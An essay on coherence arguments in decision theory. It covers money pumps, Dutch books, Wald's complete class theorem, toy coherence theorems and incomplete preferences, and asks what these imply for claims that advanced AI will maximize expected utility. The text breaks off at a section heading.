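Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that strong enough optimization should produce agents that look coherent to us, in that we could not predict any particular violation of coherence. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, tried to work out what this could mean. Yudkowsky's claim is about agents' observable behavior over time, so it needs a different definition of coherence from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which concern preferences at a single moment, mostly between lotteries that the agent will never face. Ngo considered defining coherence by utility over world-states (snapshots of the universe) and by utility over world-trajectories (entire courses of events).

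Ngo's test case is a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. If utility is over trajectories, the traveller may simply prefer to travel in a circle. The journey looks like a mistake if utility is over states, because the traveller could have stayed in San Francisco and kept the $150. Yudkowsky uses the example as a case of incoherence, so Ngo concludes that Yudkowsky must mean utility over states.

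No theorem requires utility functions to be about states, and Ngo thinks that many sensible goals aren't. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at the end of that time may contain no reliable record of whether this happened. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole piece and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or not lying, whatever the consequences, also seem to care about trajectories.

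There is a further difficulty, which I think is the more serious one for Yudkowsky's argument.

The traveller never returns to quite the same state, because they are slightly older and remember the journey. Even a utility function over states can therefore accommodate the trip. In everyday life we ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although the second offer leads to a state in which they have an ice cream and remember having refused one. We rely on our own sense of which differences matter, and no axiom prevents an agent from caring enormously about the ones we ignore. Ngo concluded that we should give up formal coherence as a predictor of real-world behaviour. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but still stood by the argument overall.

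The philosopher John Broome had raised the same problem for preferences in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers a trip to Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. This looks like a cycle. Maurice can reply that there are two ways of staying at home, and that his ranking is

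- home, having turned down Rome;
- Rome;
- mountaineering;
- home, having turned down mountaineering.

This ranking is transitive. Nobody can reveal an inconsistency by offering him a choice between the two ways of staying at home, because what he turns down depends on what is on offer. Any other cycle would disappear in the same way, so if every difference between outcomes may count, transitivity rules out nothing a person could do.

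Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice is then consistent if it is reasonable to care about cowardice, but inconsistent if he relies instead on a distinction between being home on a Tuesday and being home on a Wednesday, when nothing of interest depends on the day. This gives transitivity some content again, but only by adding a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, which the axioms were supposed to make unnecessary.

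### Values on final states only

Another way to restore content is to restrict what the utility function may depend on and then ask which policies can still maximize such a function. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) does this for a deterministic Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the next state. The process ends at time $T$, and only the state at $T$ has value in itself.

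Given values for the final states, we can work out the best policy by backward induction, starting at the end and reasoning towards the beginning. Write $V[S,t]$ for the best final value that the agent can still reach if it is in state $S$ at time $t$. Then

$$V[S,t]=\max_{S'\text{ reachable from }S}V[S',t+1],$$

and a policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to one of the reachable states with the highest $V$.

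Suppose states A, B and C have final values of 5, 3 and 0. At each step, the agent can stay where it is, move from B to A, or move from C to B. With one step left, A and B are each worth 5, but C is worth only 3 because the agent can't reach A in time. With two steps left, C is also worth 5, as long as the agent moves to B immediately. At that point, being in B has instrumental value that comes entirely from the value of ending in A.

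Now suppose that every state is reachable from every other in one step, and that we have a policy but no values. We have to find values for which the policy is optimal.

A policy of always staying put is optimal only if A, B and C are equally valuable. An agent that starts in A ends in A although it could have reached B or C, so A must be at least as valuable as both, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. But if all three values are equal, every other policy is optimal as well. By contrast, a policy of always moving to A is optimal if A is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. This result is substantive because no utility function over final states makes staying put optimal without making every other policy optimal too. Such a function would exist if it could give a point for each step on which the agent didn't move.

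The general proof extends this reasoning. Suppose that two different states at one time step can each lead to either A or B at the next, and the agent goes to A from one and to B from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires $V[A,t]\ge V[B,t]$ and the second requires $V[B,t]\ge V[A,t]$, so the two values must be equal. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must then have equal values too. If a chain of such equalities links every final state, all final states must have the same value.

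The theorem also includes the converse, that policies without such a chain are optimal for some non-uniform values. To prove it, Wentworth and Lorell sort the final states into groups whose values must be equal, then rank the groups by which ones the policy chooses over which. The ranking must contain no cycles. They write that any cycle would be another inconsistent preference, but by their own definition it need not be. For example, an agent might have three starting states. From the first, it can reach A or B, and goes to A. From the second, it can reach B or C, and goes to B. From the third, it can reach C or A, and goes to C. No two starting states offer the same pair of options, so the agent never chooses inconsistently between any pair. But the policy is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C at least as much as A, which makes all three equal.

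The theorem is correct if "inconsistent" covers cycles, like the circular trader's, as well as changes of mind about a single pair. Suppose we draw an arrow from X to Y whenever the policy ends in X from a state where it could have reached Y. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every arrow, X is worth at least as much as Y. If we can get from every final state to every other by following arrows, the values must be uniform. Otherwise, we can collapse each set of states that lie on a common loop into one group and rank the groups, which gives non-uniform values for which the policy is optimal.

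### A cache that doesn't add up

A few months earlier, Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) had discussed a cycle of this kind, in which a system swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If the system chose at random between options of equal value, its consistent swaps would imply that each food is strictly better than the one before, which is impossible. If it can break ties in any way, the three foods must have equal value. The system could still have real preferences about other things, but its utility function becomes a little more trivial with each option added to the cycle.

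The essay mainly aims to explain coherence by comparing an agent to a program with a cache, which stores results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. Suppose a program is calculating the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, and three neighbouring entries in the cache are 3, 5 and 11. We know that something has gone wrong because 3 and 5 make 8, and we don't need to look at the rest of the cache or redo the calculation.

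An agent that plans ahead can store values in the same way. In Wentworth's example, a player has a whole number between 0 and 99 and ten turns in which to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5 (and otherwise leave it unchanged), or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. The player's utility depends only on the final number and is given by a table. From 23, the player can get to 25, 22, 23 or 70, so the stored value of having 23 on one turn should equal the highest stored value among those four numbers on the next turn.

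That condition, known as a Bellman equation, is the same whatever the table of utilities contains. We can therefore check a system's stored values against it without knowing the system's goals. If the values violate the condition, they don't correctly track *any* utility function over final numbers. Wentworth suggests that people's values go wrong in this way when they come to value something for its usefulness although it isn't useful, for example because they have heard a catchy slogan about its importance.

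The test works only because intermediate numbers have no value of their own. Suppose the system gives 23 a stored value of 50, but the best number it can reach on the next turn has a stored value of 40. If intermediate numbers may count, we can assign a value of 10 to having 23 on that turn, which makes the stored values consistent again. Wentworth confirms in the discussion of the essay that one can do this for any stored values by working backwards from the last turn. This is why he thinks coherence is informative about long-range planning in particular, whereas even a rock maximizes some utility function over the short term.

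A reader objected that this leaves out a lot of people. For example, Bob may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act with honour in the meantime. He neither plans purely for the long run nor lacks goals altogether, and a utility function over his final bank balance won't describe him.

### How far the toy theorem extends

Wentworth and Lorell argue that their theorem about exactly optimal policies is also relevant to agents that make mistakes. If a policy comes within some small amount $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value, an inconsistent preference between two states implies that their values differ by at most $\epsilon$, whereas under an exactly optimal policy they would be equal. This seems right for a single pair, but the differences can add up along a chain of preferences. If a cookie is worth 2, a carrot 1 and a pizza 0, a system that tolerates a loss of 1 on any one choice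 can swap the cookie for the carrot, the carrot for the pizza, and the pizza for the cookie. The values of the cookie and the pizza differ by twice the tolerance. In a cycle of a hundred options, two values could differ by 99 times the tolerance, so a long cycle is weaker evidence than a short one that the agent has no real preference among its members.

The lack of uncertainty is a more serious limitation, and Wentworth and Lorell regard it as the main reason to call the theorem a toy. They think it would be easy to allow actions with random results, but the proof fails if the agent can't observe the current state, because the agent then has no state value to act on. The agent may also need to store information for later, which raises questions about memory. Unlike Savage's theorem, this one also doesn't derive probabilities from behaviour.

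The theorem also depends on some final states being reachable by more than one path. In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a reader pointed out that the theorem is trivial if the agent always starts in the same state and paths never rejoin after they branch. Only one path then leads to each final state, so whichever path the agent takes is the best way to reach that state. The reply accepted this as technically correct.

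Another reader showed how easily this can happen. A visitor can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and can reach prize room A or prize room B from either. If he goes to A from the front and to B from the side, he can be maximizing utility over final states only if the rooms are equally valuable. But if the final state also records his route, then reaching A from the front and reaching A from the side are different final states. His policy is then the best one if going straight ahead, as he does both times, earns three extra points. When states contain their own history, different paths never lead to the same state, so utility over final states is equivalent to utility over histories.

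In physics this may literally be true. The fundamental laws are reversible, so a preference never to use one's little finger is in principle equivalent to some absurdly complicated preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. The reader who raised this point considered it an irrelevant technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, many routes lead to the same result. Someone who cares what a ledger will show in 2050 can do as they please for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. That answer is reasonable, but the paths merge only in a description that leaves out the molecules, and somebody has to choose that description.

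### A representation result, and who chooses its domain

The toy theorem characterises the policies that fit a non-uniform utility function over final states. It is therefore a representation result, and it has content because some policies fit no such function. It addresses the same kind of question as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but starts from behaviour rather than axioms about preferences.

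The toy theorem isn't a coherence theorem in the sense used here. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) had argued that none of the results usually cited under that name show that agents who can't be represented as expected utility maximizers are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and the toy theorem doesn't show this either. A woman who could live in any of three cities might be unable to decide which she likes best, and so always stay where she is. No non-uniform utility function over cities fits her policy, but we haven't identified anything that she wants and could have had. Wentworth and Lorell present it as an advantage that their proof needs no money pumps or adversaries, but it needs none because it isn't meant to show that anyone loses.

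It also doesn't follow that a selection process would remove her, or a machine like her, because that depends on what the developer wants. A developer would scrap robots that stay put if they were meant to bring things to a particular place, but not if they were meant to hold down paper.

Wentworth and Lorell think the triviality objection mostly reflects ignorance of what coherence means, because coherence has always been about utility over some specific things. (They make an exception for Shah, who they say knew this and was making a different point.) One of their readers accepted the theorem but replied that limiting it to specific things concedes most of the objection. According to this reader, people first say that any sufficiently intelligent system will maximize utility, which is true but harmless if any utility function counts. They then describe the dangers of systems that maximize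 utility over things like money or energy, without showing that the systems we build will be of that kind.

Wentworth offered two answers. His older answer was that developers will train systems to use certain resources efficiently because people care about those resources and can measure them. He now prefers the answer that a system with a lot of influence on distant parts of the world, for example through making and carrying out long-term plans, must approximately maximize a utility function over those parts. The older answer gives a reason to expect a particular domain, but it is a prediction about developers and training, not a theorem. The newer answer comes close to assuming its conclusion, depending on how we define influence. The reader pointed out that any system affects the distant future somehow, and one can always choose a utility function that favors those effects. A system can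 also have preferences about a resource, and plans that involve it, without trying to get as much of it as possible.

So the choice of domain needs support from outside the theorem. Broome would justify it by what is reasonable to care about, which may be a poor guide to a machine. For a trained system, its training and its behavior in new situations would be more useful evidence. If we fix a domain in advance, fit a utility function to some of the system's choices, and correctly predict the others, we have some reason to think we chose the domain well. The function that awards a point for following the policy could never pass this test, because it yields no predictions.

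Experimenters have an advantage over observers because they write the options themselves. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using theorems about choice and belief to assess AI models, partly because researchers can easily generate many test problems. Many of these theorems come with a measure of how badly a set of answers violates their conditions, so the result need not be a simple pass or fail. The paper stresses that a model could satisfy all the axioms of subjective expected utility with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. Whether a model fails also depends on the domain the experimenter chooses for the utility function. If a model always picks the option listed first, the experimenter will record inconsistent preferences among the options, but a utility function over positions on the page would fit its answers perfectly.

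## From breaking an axiom to suffering a sure loss

Once we have fixed what counts as an outcome, we can ask what happens to an agent whose preferences break an axiom. Ramsey argued that inconsistent betting odds expose a person to loss, and Gustafsson traces the first money-pump example for preferences to a 1955 paper by Davidson and two colleagues. These arguments work well for some violations and poorly for others, and all rely on assumptions about how the agent makes decisions.

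### The pump for circular preferences

The dean took $60 from the academic through three trades, each of which she preferred to make. A single payment is enough for the argument, so from here on the first two trades are free and only the last costs $20. The argument assumes that:

- someone offers all three trades in this order;
- the agent accepts every trade it prefers;
- it prefers what it gets in the last trade by enough of a margin to pay something for it;
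- its preferences stay the same throughout;
- it doesn't plan ahead or bind itself to refuse later offers.

Gustafsson considers an agent that plans by picking an acceptable final result and heading for it, without asking whether it will change course on the way. Such an agent can still suffer a sure loss. For example, the academic might decide to trade her full professorship (A) for the assistant professorship (C), then trade that for the associate professorship (B), and stop there. But once she has B, she prefers A less $20 to B, so she pays $20 to return to A, which she could have kept for free.

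### Looking ahead

She can escape by predicting her later choices and reasoning backwards from them, which leads her to take C and stop. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) discusses a pump, published by Rabinowicz in 2000, that defeats this defence. The dean makes three offers in total, and whenever she refuses one, he repeats it. The trades are A for C, C for B, and B for A less $20.

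At the last offer she will accept whatever trade she is offered, because each trade gives her something she prefers. Suppose she accepted the first offer and holds C. If she accepts the next one, she will end up with A less $20. If she refuses it, she will get the same offer again, accept it, and end up with B. She prefers A less $20, so she accepts. Now suppose she refused the first offer and still holds A. Accepting the next offer leads to B and refusing it leads to C. She prefers B, so she accepts. Her first choice is therefore between A less $20 and B, and she prefers A less $20. So she makes all three trades and loses $20.

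This requires her to predict what she would do after refusing the first offer, even though refusing it would be a mistake by her own standards. Someone who has just made one mistake might make another, or expect to. If she thinks she would handle the later trades badly, refusing the first offer might be the better choice.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem by putting the payment first. The academic has A, and the dean makes these offers:

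1. She can pay $20 to keep A and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, and that is the end of it.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C or keep A.

She would take C at the third offer, so her choice at the second is between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice at the first is therefore between A less $20 and B, and she pays the $20. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

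This version doesn't depend on what she would do after a mistake. Suppose it were reasonable to refuse the first offer. Then she would still be thinking clearly at the second. If it were reasonable to refuse that one too, she would go on to take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is unreasonable and she takes B. She prefers A less $20 to B, so refusing the first offer is also unreasonable.

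The loss can be large. Suppose that paying one extra cent never reverses her preference between neighbouring options in the circle, however much she is already paying. The first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. The next is B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, A for $999,999.99, and so on, down to C for one cent. She prefers each offer to the one after it, and C for a cent to keeping A for free, so she accepts the first. She has to believe that the dean would really make all of the roughly one hundred million offers, which limits how often anyone is likely to run the scheme.

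Gustafsson agrees that her payment makes sense given her preferences, since she knows that she would not have kept A. He objects to the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents her from keeping A for free.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way out, called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. The academic could resolve to refuse all three offers. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when only A and C are left and she prefers C.

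Gustafsson considers three ways she could come to refuse it. She might refuse against her own preference, which he regards as irrational because her preferences are supposed to include everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changed her preferences, so that she now prefers A to C, she does escape, but only by giving up the cyclic preferences that the argument was meant to criticise. If adopting the plan makes her unable to take C, then she had an extra option at the start, to bind herself in advance. We should add that option to the problem, and it might have drawbacks serious enough to put her off.

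She might instead care about keeping to plans, or about not being a money pump. But by the third offer she can no longer lose money to the dean. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to turn down C to stick to a past decision whose reasons no longer apply, much as it is irrational to finish a bad meal because you paid for it.

These replies are more persuasive about rational people than about machines. An engineer could write a program that carries out its plan even when it would otherwise choose something else, and the program wouldn't lose $20 even if we called it irrational. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online discussion, quotes and criticises the premise behind Gustafsson's replies, his principle of Decision-Tree Separability. On this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. "Memoryless" is a slight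 exaggeration, because the academic may remember everything that has happened. But the principle doesn't let her count her memory of a plan as a reason to refuse C, which she would need to do to avoid the loss.

So circular preferences lead to a loss for agents that look ahead and choose by their current preferences at every step. An agent that can bind itself to a plan at little cost may keep its circular preferences and avoid the loss.

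### Pumps for the other axioms

A money pump can exploit violations of independence in a similar way. Suppose a gambler prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This violates independence, because each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair and a 75% chance of getting nothing.

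Say she has a ticket that gives her a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where she has an 80% chance of $4,000, so her overall chance of winning is 20%. If she reaches the second round, a dealer will offer her $3,000 for sure in exchange for her place. He will promise now not to make that offer if she pays him $5. She knows that she would accept the offer, so refusing to pay amounts to having a 25% chance of $3,000. If she prefers the original gamble enough to pay $5 for it, she pays. She could have kept that gamble for free by turning down both offers, so she is $5 poorer than she needed to be, however the draws turn out.

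Gustafsson needs further axioms for milder violations. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok but is indifferent between a coin toss for Cardiff and a coin toss for Bangkok, where losing either toss means staying at home. We can make Cardiff slightly worse, so that she still prefers it to Bangkok but now prefers the toss for Bangkok to the toss for Cardiff. Then we can run the pump for reversals. This step uses transitivity, and it also requires completeness to rule out her having no view about the two tosses. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity also relies on completeness, and his argument for continuity relies on all the other axioms.

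Gustafsson's argument for continuity is also only *almost* a money pump, as he says himself. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one but refuse to accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. If she faces a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, she will pay a fixed amount to remove it, and she would pay the same amount if the risk were a thousand times smaller. He finds it compelling that a rational agent would not do this, but she does get something she wants for her money, a lower risk of death.

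This exception matters for the claim that every agent not describable as an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. An agent might always minimize its chance of death and consider candy only when choosing between equally safe options. Such an agent can compare every pair of lotteries, and its preferences satisfy transitivity and independence. If it plans ahead, it never needs to pay for something it could have kept. But no ordinary utility function fits it, because the disutility of death would have to be infinite. The exception is small in practice, because a very large finite disutility would predict nearly all of the same choices.

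Expected utility maximizers can also follow dominated strategies if there are infinitely many offers. Suppose a dealer gives you a dollar each time you accept an offer, but if you never stop, you have to return everything and pay him a dollar. Wherever you stop, you would have done better to stop one offer later. Gustafsson replies that a maximizer with foresight need not accept every offer, so it need not end up *paying* for what it could have kept. It does have to forgo a sure gain, so he bases his arguments on exploitation alone.

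### Betting odds that guarantee a loss

Dutch book arguments are about degrees of belief. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the bridge is open, and another pays $1 if it is closed. Our consultant considers $0.60 a fair price for the first and $0.50 for the second, and will buy or sell at those prices. A bookmaker sells her one of each for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so she gets back $1 and loses $0.10 whether the bridge is open or closed.

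If her prices were $0.60 and $0.30, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for $0.90, and she would have to pay out $1, so she would again lose ten cents.

At $0.60 and $0.40 she is safe. Suppose she buys $x$ tickets on "open" and $y$ tickets on "closed", where a negative number means that she sells. Her gain is

$$0.4x - 0.4y = 0.4(x-y)\ \text{ if the bridge is open,}$$

$$-0.6x + 0.6y = -0.6(x-y)\ \text{ if it is closed.}$$

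If one of these is negative, the other is positive, so she can't lose both ways.

De Finetti proved the general result, which Seidenfeld (2007) presents in *Decision Theories for Some IPs* (IP stands for imprecise probability). If no probability distribution makes the agent's fair prices equal to the expected payoffs, some finite combination of bets guarantees the agent a loss. If some distribution does, no finite combination guarantees a loss. Each bet at a fair price has an average gain of zero under that distribution, so any finite combination of these bets does too, but a combination that lost money in every state would have a negative average gain.

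The theorem assumes that the agent is willing to bet at these prices, at least for small stakes, and to accept any combination of the bets. It constrains only the prices, which we interpret as degrees of belief, so an academic whose odds on the bridge are coherent can still trade one contract for another until she is back at the first.

Seidenfeld notes that de Finetti's theorem concerns bets made at a single time, so it doesn't cover how the agent should revise its prices when it learns something. An agent can also avoid a sure loss without having a single price for each bet. Suppose the consultant will buy a ticket on "open" for up to $0.50 but sell one only for $0.70 or more, and that her limits for "closed" are $0.30 and $0.50. If she buys both tickets, she pays at most $0.80 for a sure dollar. If she sells both, she collects at least $1.20 and pays out a dollar. Her prices don't expose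 her to a sure loss, but they are consistent with any probability of an open bridge from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Undominated choices and prior probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is closer to the general claim because it is about what agents do. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, and the agent can bet on either one or play safe, with payoffs measured in utility.

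| Act | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on state 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Play safe | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide which bet to make | 5 | 5 |

Neither bet does better than playing safe in both states, but the coin toss does, because it pays 5 on average in each state. No prior probability makes playing safe the best act. If state 1 has probability $p$, the bets are worth $10p$ and $10(1-p)$, and the larger is always at least 5.

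If the safe payoff rises to 6, no mixture of the two bets beats playing safe in both states. An agent that makes the first bet with probability $q$ and the second otherwise gets an average of $10q$ in state 1 and $10(1-q)$ in state 2. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is below 6. Playing safe is also the best act under the prior $p = 1/2$, where both bets are worth 5.

The two properties occur together in general. Seidenfeld cites a theorem that the economist David Pearce published in 1984. With finitely many states and acts and known utilities, an act that is best under no prior is worse in every state than some mixture of the available acts. When there are two states, we can plot each act as a point, with its payoff in state 1 on one axis and its payoff in state 2 on the other. The mixtures fill in the shape between the points. If nothing in this shape is better than a given act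 in both states, we can draw a straight line through the act with the whole shape on or below it, and the slope of the line gives a prior under which the act is best.

An act that pays 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 is dominated by one that pays 10 and 5, but it is still among the best if state 1 is certain. To rule out such cases, we have to require that the prior give every state a positive probability.

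Wald's theorem extends this to agents that make observations before they act. Each row of the table is now a whole policy, such as "carry an umbrella if the forecast is rain, and leave it at home otherwise", and the entries are the policy's average payoffs when it rains and when it doesn't. According to the online encyclopedia Arbital's page *Coherence theorems*, every undominated policy can be viewed as the policy of an agent that starts with a prior, updates it by Bayes's rule, and maximizes expected utility.

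This is a strong result, but it assumes numerical payoffs. Anyone who can fill in the column of numbers for a state has a complete ordering of the outcomes in that state. The woman who couldn't decide which of three cities she liked best could not fill in such a column. The numbers must also give the value of gambles with known odds, because we counted an even chance of 10 and 0 as worth 5. Some people who dislike risk might prefer a safe 4 to that coin toss. So the theorem assumes expected utility for coin tosses and derives it for states whose probabilities are not given.

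The agent's choice must not affect the state either. In an example of Seidenfeld's, one act pays 3 in the first state and 1 in the second, while a second act pays 4 in the first state and 2 in the second. The second act pays more in both states. But if choosing the first act makes the first state almost certain, and choosing the second makes the second state almost certain, the agent will get about 3 from the first act and about 2 from the second.

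Seidenfeld also describes rules for agents that have no single prior and still avoid sure losses to bookmakers. One is to judge each act by its worst expected payoff over a range of priors. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of state 1 is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4, and the safe payoff is 4. Each bet's expected payoff could be as low as 2.5, so the agent takes the safe payoff if it can't toss a coin, and tosses the coin if it can.

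The order of events matters here. Suppose the coin lands before the agent chooses. If it lands heads, the plan is to bet on state 1, but that bet could be worth only 2.5, so the agent takes the safe option, which is worth 4. It does the same on tails, although the plan would have given it an average of 5 in either state. Such an agent would benefit from resolute choice, which means sticking to the plan. Without it, the agent is safe from bookmakers but can still follow a plan that is worse on average in every state.

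### Omohundro's vulnerabilities and Yudkowsky's spotlights

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, uses arguments like these to predict what self-improving AI systems would be like. He sees little reason to expect a system with a complicated history to obey somebody's list of axioms, so he thinks it is a stronger argument to show that breaking them creates "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from its own point of view. One of his examples is a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection in a car bumper. Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that animals encounter, but he argues that a self-improving system will look for its own in advance and remove them, whatever its initial design. He presents it as a theorem that a system with none left must behave as a "rational economic agent", with a utility function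 and subjective probabilities.

The mathematical argument is in an appendix to *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). Smith (2008) retells it approvingly in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*. First, a money pump rules out circular preferences. Then a bookmaker exploits any agent that doesn't value a lottery at the average value of its prizes.

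The second step is weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent values A at $100 and B at nothing, but would pay $60 for an even chance of either. The bookmaker sells it that chance for $60, tosses the coin, and buys back the prize for $100 or for nothing. He makes $10 on average but loses $40 whenever A comes up, so he needs many rounds to be confident of a profit. By the same reasoning, anyone who sells an even chance of $100 for $40 would be irrational. But people whose satisfaction grows more slowly than their wealth do this, people who buy fire insurance make a similar trade, and they can all be maximizing expected utility. If we measure the values in utility instead of dollars, the agent's loss is no longer money that the bookmaker can collect.

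Yudkowsky made the case for a wider audience in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which asks why expected utility should be the right way to make decisions, and why an AI would care that it is popular among academics. He answers that many theorems point to the same structure. If we can't view an agent's behaviour as maximizing expected utility, he argues, the agent must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. A review that accompanies the essay says that critics often focus on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which it doesn't consider the main coherence theorem. It instead directs readers to results such as Wald's and Savage's, which don't assume that the agent already has probabilities.

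### Whether there are any coherence theorems

To show that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim establishes it, the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through them one by one in *There are no coherence theorems*. (Bolker's theorem in the table is the one for Jeffrey's theory, and Cox's is a theorem about representing degrees of belief as probabilities.)

| Theorem | Premises | Conclusion | Connection with loss |
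|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms on preferences | Expected utility, with given probabilities | None |
| Savage | Axioms on preferences between acts | Expected utility, with derived probabilities | None |
| Bolker | Axioms on preferences between propositions | Expected utility, with less unique probabilities | None |
| Cox | Rules for degrees of belief | Degrees of belief can be rescaled into probabilities | None |
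| Dutch book | The agent bets at its fair prices | Prices that don't fit a probability distribution lead to a sure loss | Beliefs only |
| Complete class | Utilities for every outcome in every state | Undominated policies maximize expected utility under some prior | Yes, given the utilities |

Thornley also objects that Omohundro ignores completeness and so treats preferences without cycles as if they formed a full ranking. He adds that Omohundro omits continuity and simplifies a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green that had assumed every axiom except independence. These objections seem right. An agent that can't compare two options lacks a full ranking even though it has no cycle to exploit.

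Gustafsson does argue for each axiom in his book, but it appeared after most of the writing that Thornley criticises, and its conclusions depend on premises such as Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson also aims to show what rationality requires of an agent, while the writers Thornley criticises want to predict what advanced AI will do.

Several readers replied that his conclusion depends on an unusually narrow definition of a coherence theorem. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* would have expected von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to count. Arbital's wide definition covers theorems on which an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens", and its page also includes results that only translate one description into another.

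Another reader gave a small theorem of the kind Thornley seemed to deny existed. Suppose an agent has a price for every move between situations, and never loses money overall on a sequence of moves that returns it to its starting point. If it would pay $2 to move from X to Y and $3 to move from Y to Z, then it must demand at least $5 to move from Z back to X, because otherwise it would lose money on the round trip. Avoiding exploitation therefore rules out circular preferences.

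Thornley accepted that this is a theorem, but replied that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. The stronger claim, he said, is false whatever we call it. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a price for every move, which implies that its preferences are complete. His critic agreed, but thought it unfair to read informal descriptions of theorems as if they listed every premise. If we also assume complete and transitive preferences, Wald's theorem does connect undominated behaviour with expected utility.

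I think Thornley is right about the mathematics, and that this matters more than which results we call "coherence theorems". His opponents are right that the term often has a wider meaning, and that a theorem can support a conclusion about AI when combined with other premises. But Yudkowsky's image of many spotlights suggests that each theorem independently supports the whole conclusion, when most of them assume a large part of it. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book theorem don't show that an agent must be able to compare outcomes, and adding more results like them wouldn't change that.

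Thornley and the critic who supplied the theorem disagreed less about AI risk than the title suggested. Both held that such results can't establish the danger by themselves, and that one has to argue separately that an AI will have goals at all. Thornley also argues that no money pump can establish completeness, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every money pump by remembering what it has turned down.

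## Incomplete preferences that cannot be exploited

Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms all rely on completeness, so a separate argument for completeness is needed to show that every agent other than an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies. Economists have long doubted this axiom. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann thought that it, like some of the others, was false of real people, and that it was also hard to accept as an ideal.

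### Gaps and ties

Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If we add a bill to one pot, she will prefer that pot, and if we remove a bill from it, she will prefer the other. She is indifferent between the original pots, so any small change breaks the tie.

Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she has no preference here, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't give her one, though adding a million dollars might. She has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved. She finds neither option at least as good as the other.

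Let A be the egg with a $20 note, A− the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. No utility function fits these preferences. If we treated the gaps as ties, B would need the same utility as both A and A−, but A must have a higher utility than A−.

If we make her choose between the egg and the album, her pick won't tell us whether she had a preference, a tie or a gap. To find out, we would have to repeat the offer and try sweetened versions of it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers who collect preference data for language models usually force people to name the better of two answers. A rater who finds the answers incomparable may name one today and the other tomorrow, and her choices will then look irrational if the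 system assumes her preferences are complete.

### Chang's money pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in 1997. The agent starts with A and knows what is coming:

1. It can keep A, and that is the end of it, or swap A for B.
2. If it swapped, it can keep B or swap B for A−.

The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may make the first swap. It doesn't prefer B to A− either, so it may make the second. If it makes both, it ends up with just the egg, when it could have kept both the egg and the $20.

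But this agent could refuse either swap without acting against any preference, and would then end up with A or B, neither of which is worse than anything it could have had. The academic with circular preferences lost her money because she strictly preferred each trade. If this agent tosses a coin at each offer, it will lose $20 a quarter of the time. Whether it loses anything depends on how it chooses when it prefers neither option.

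### Remembering what it turned down

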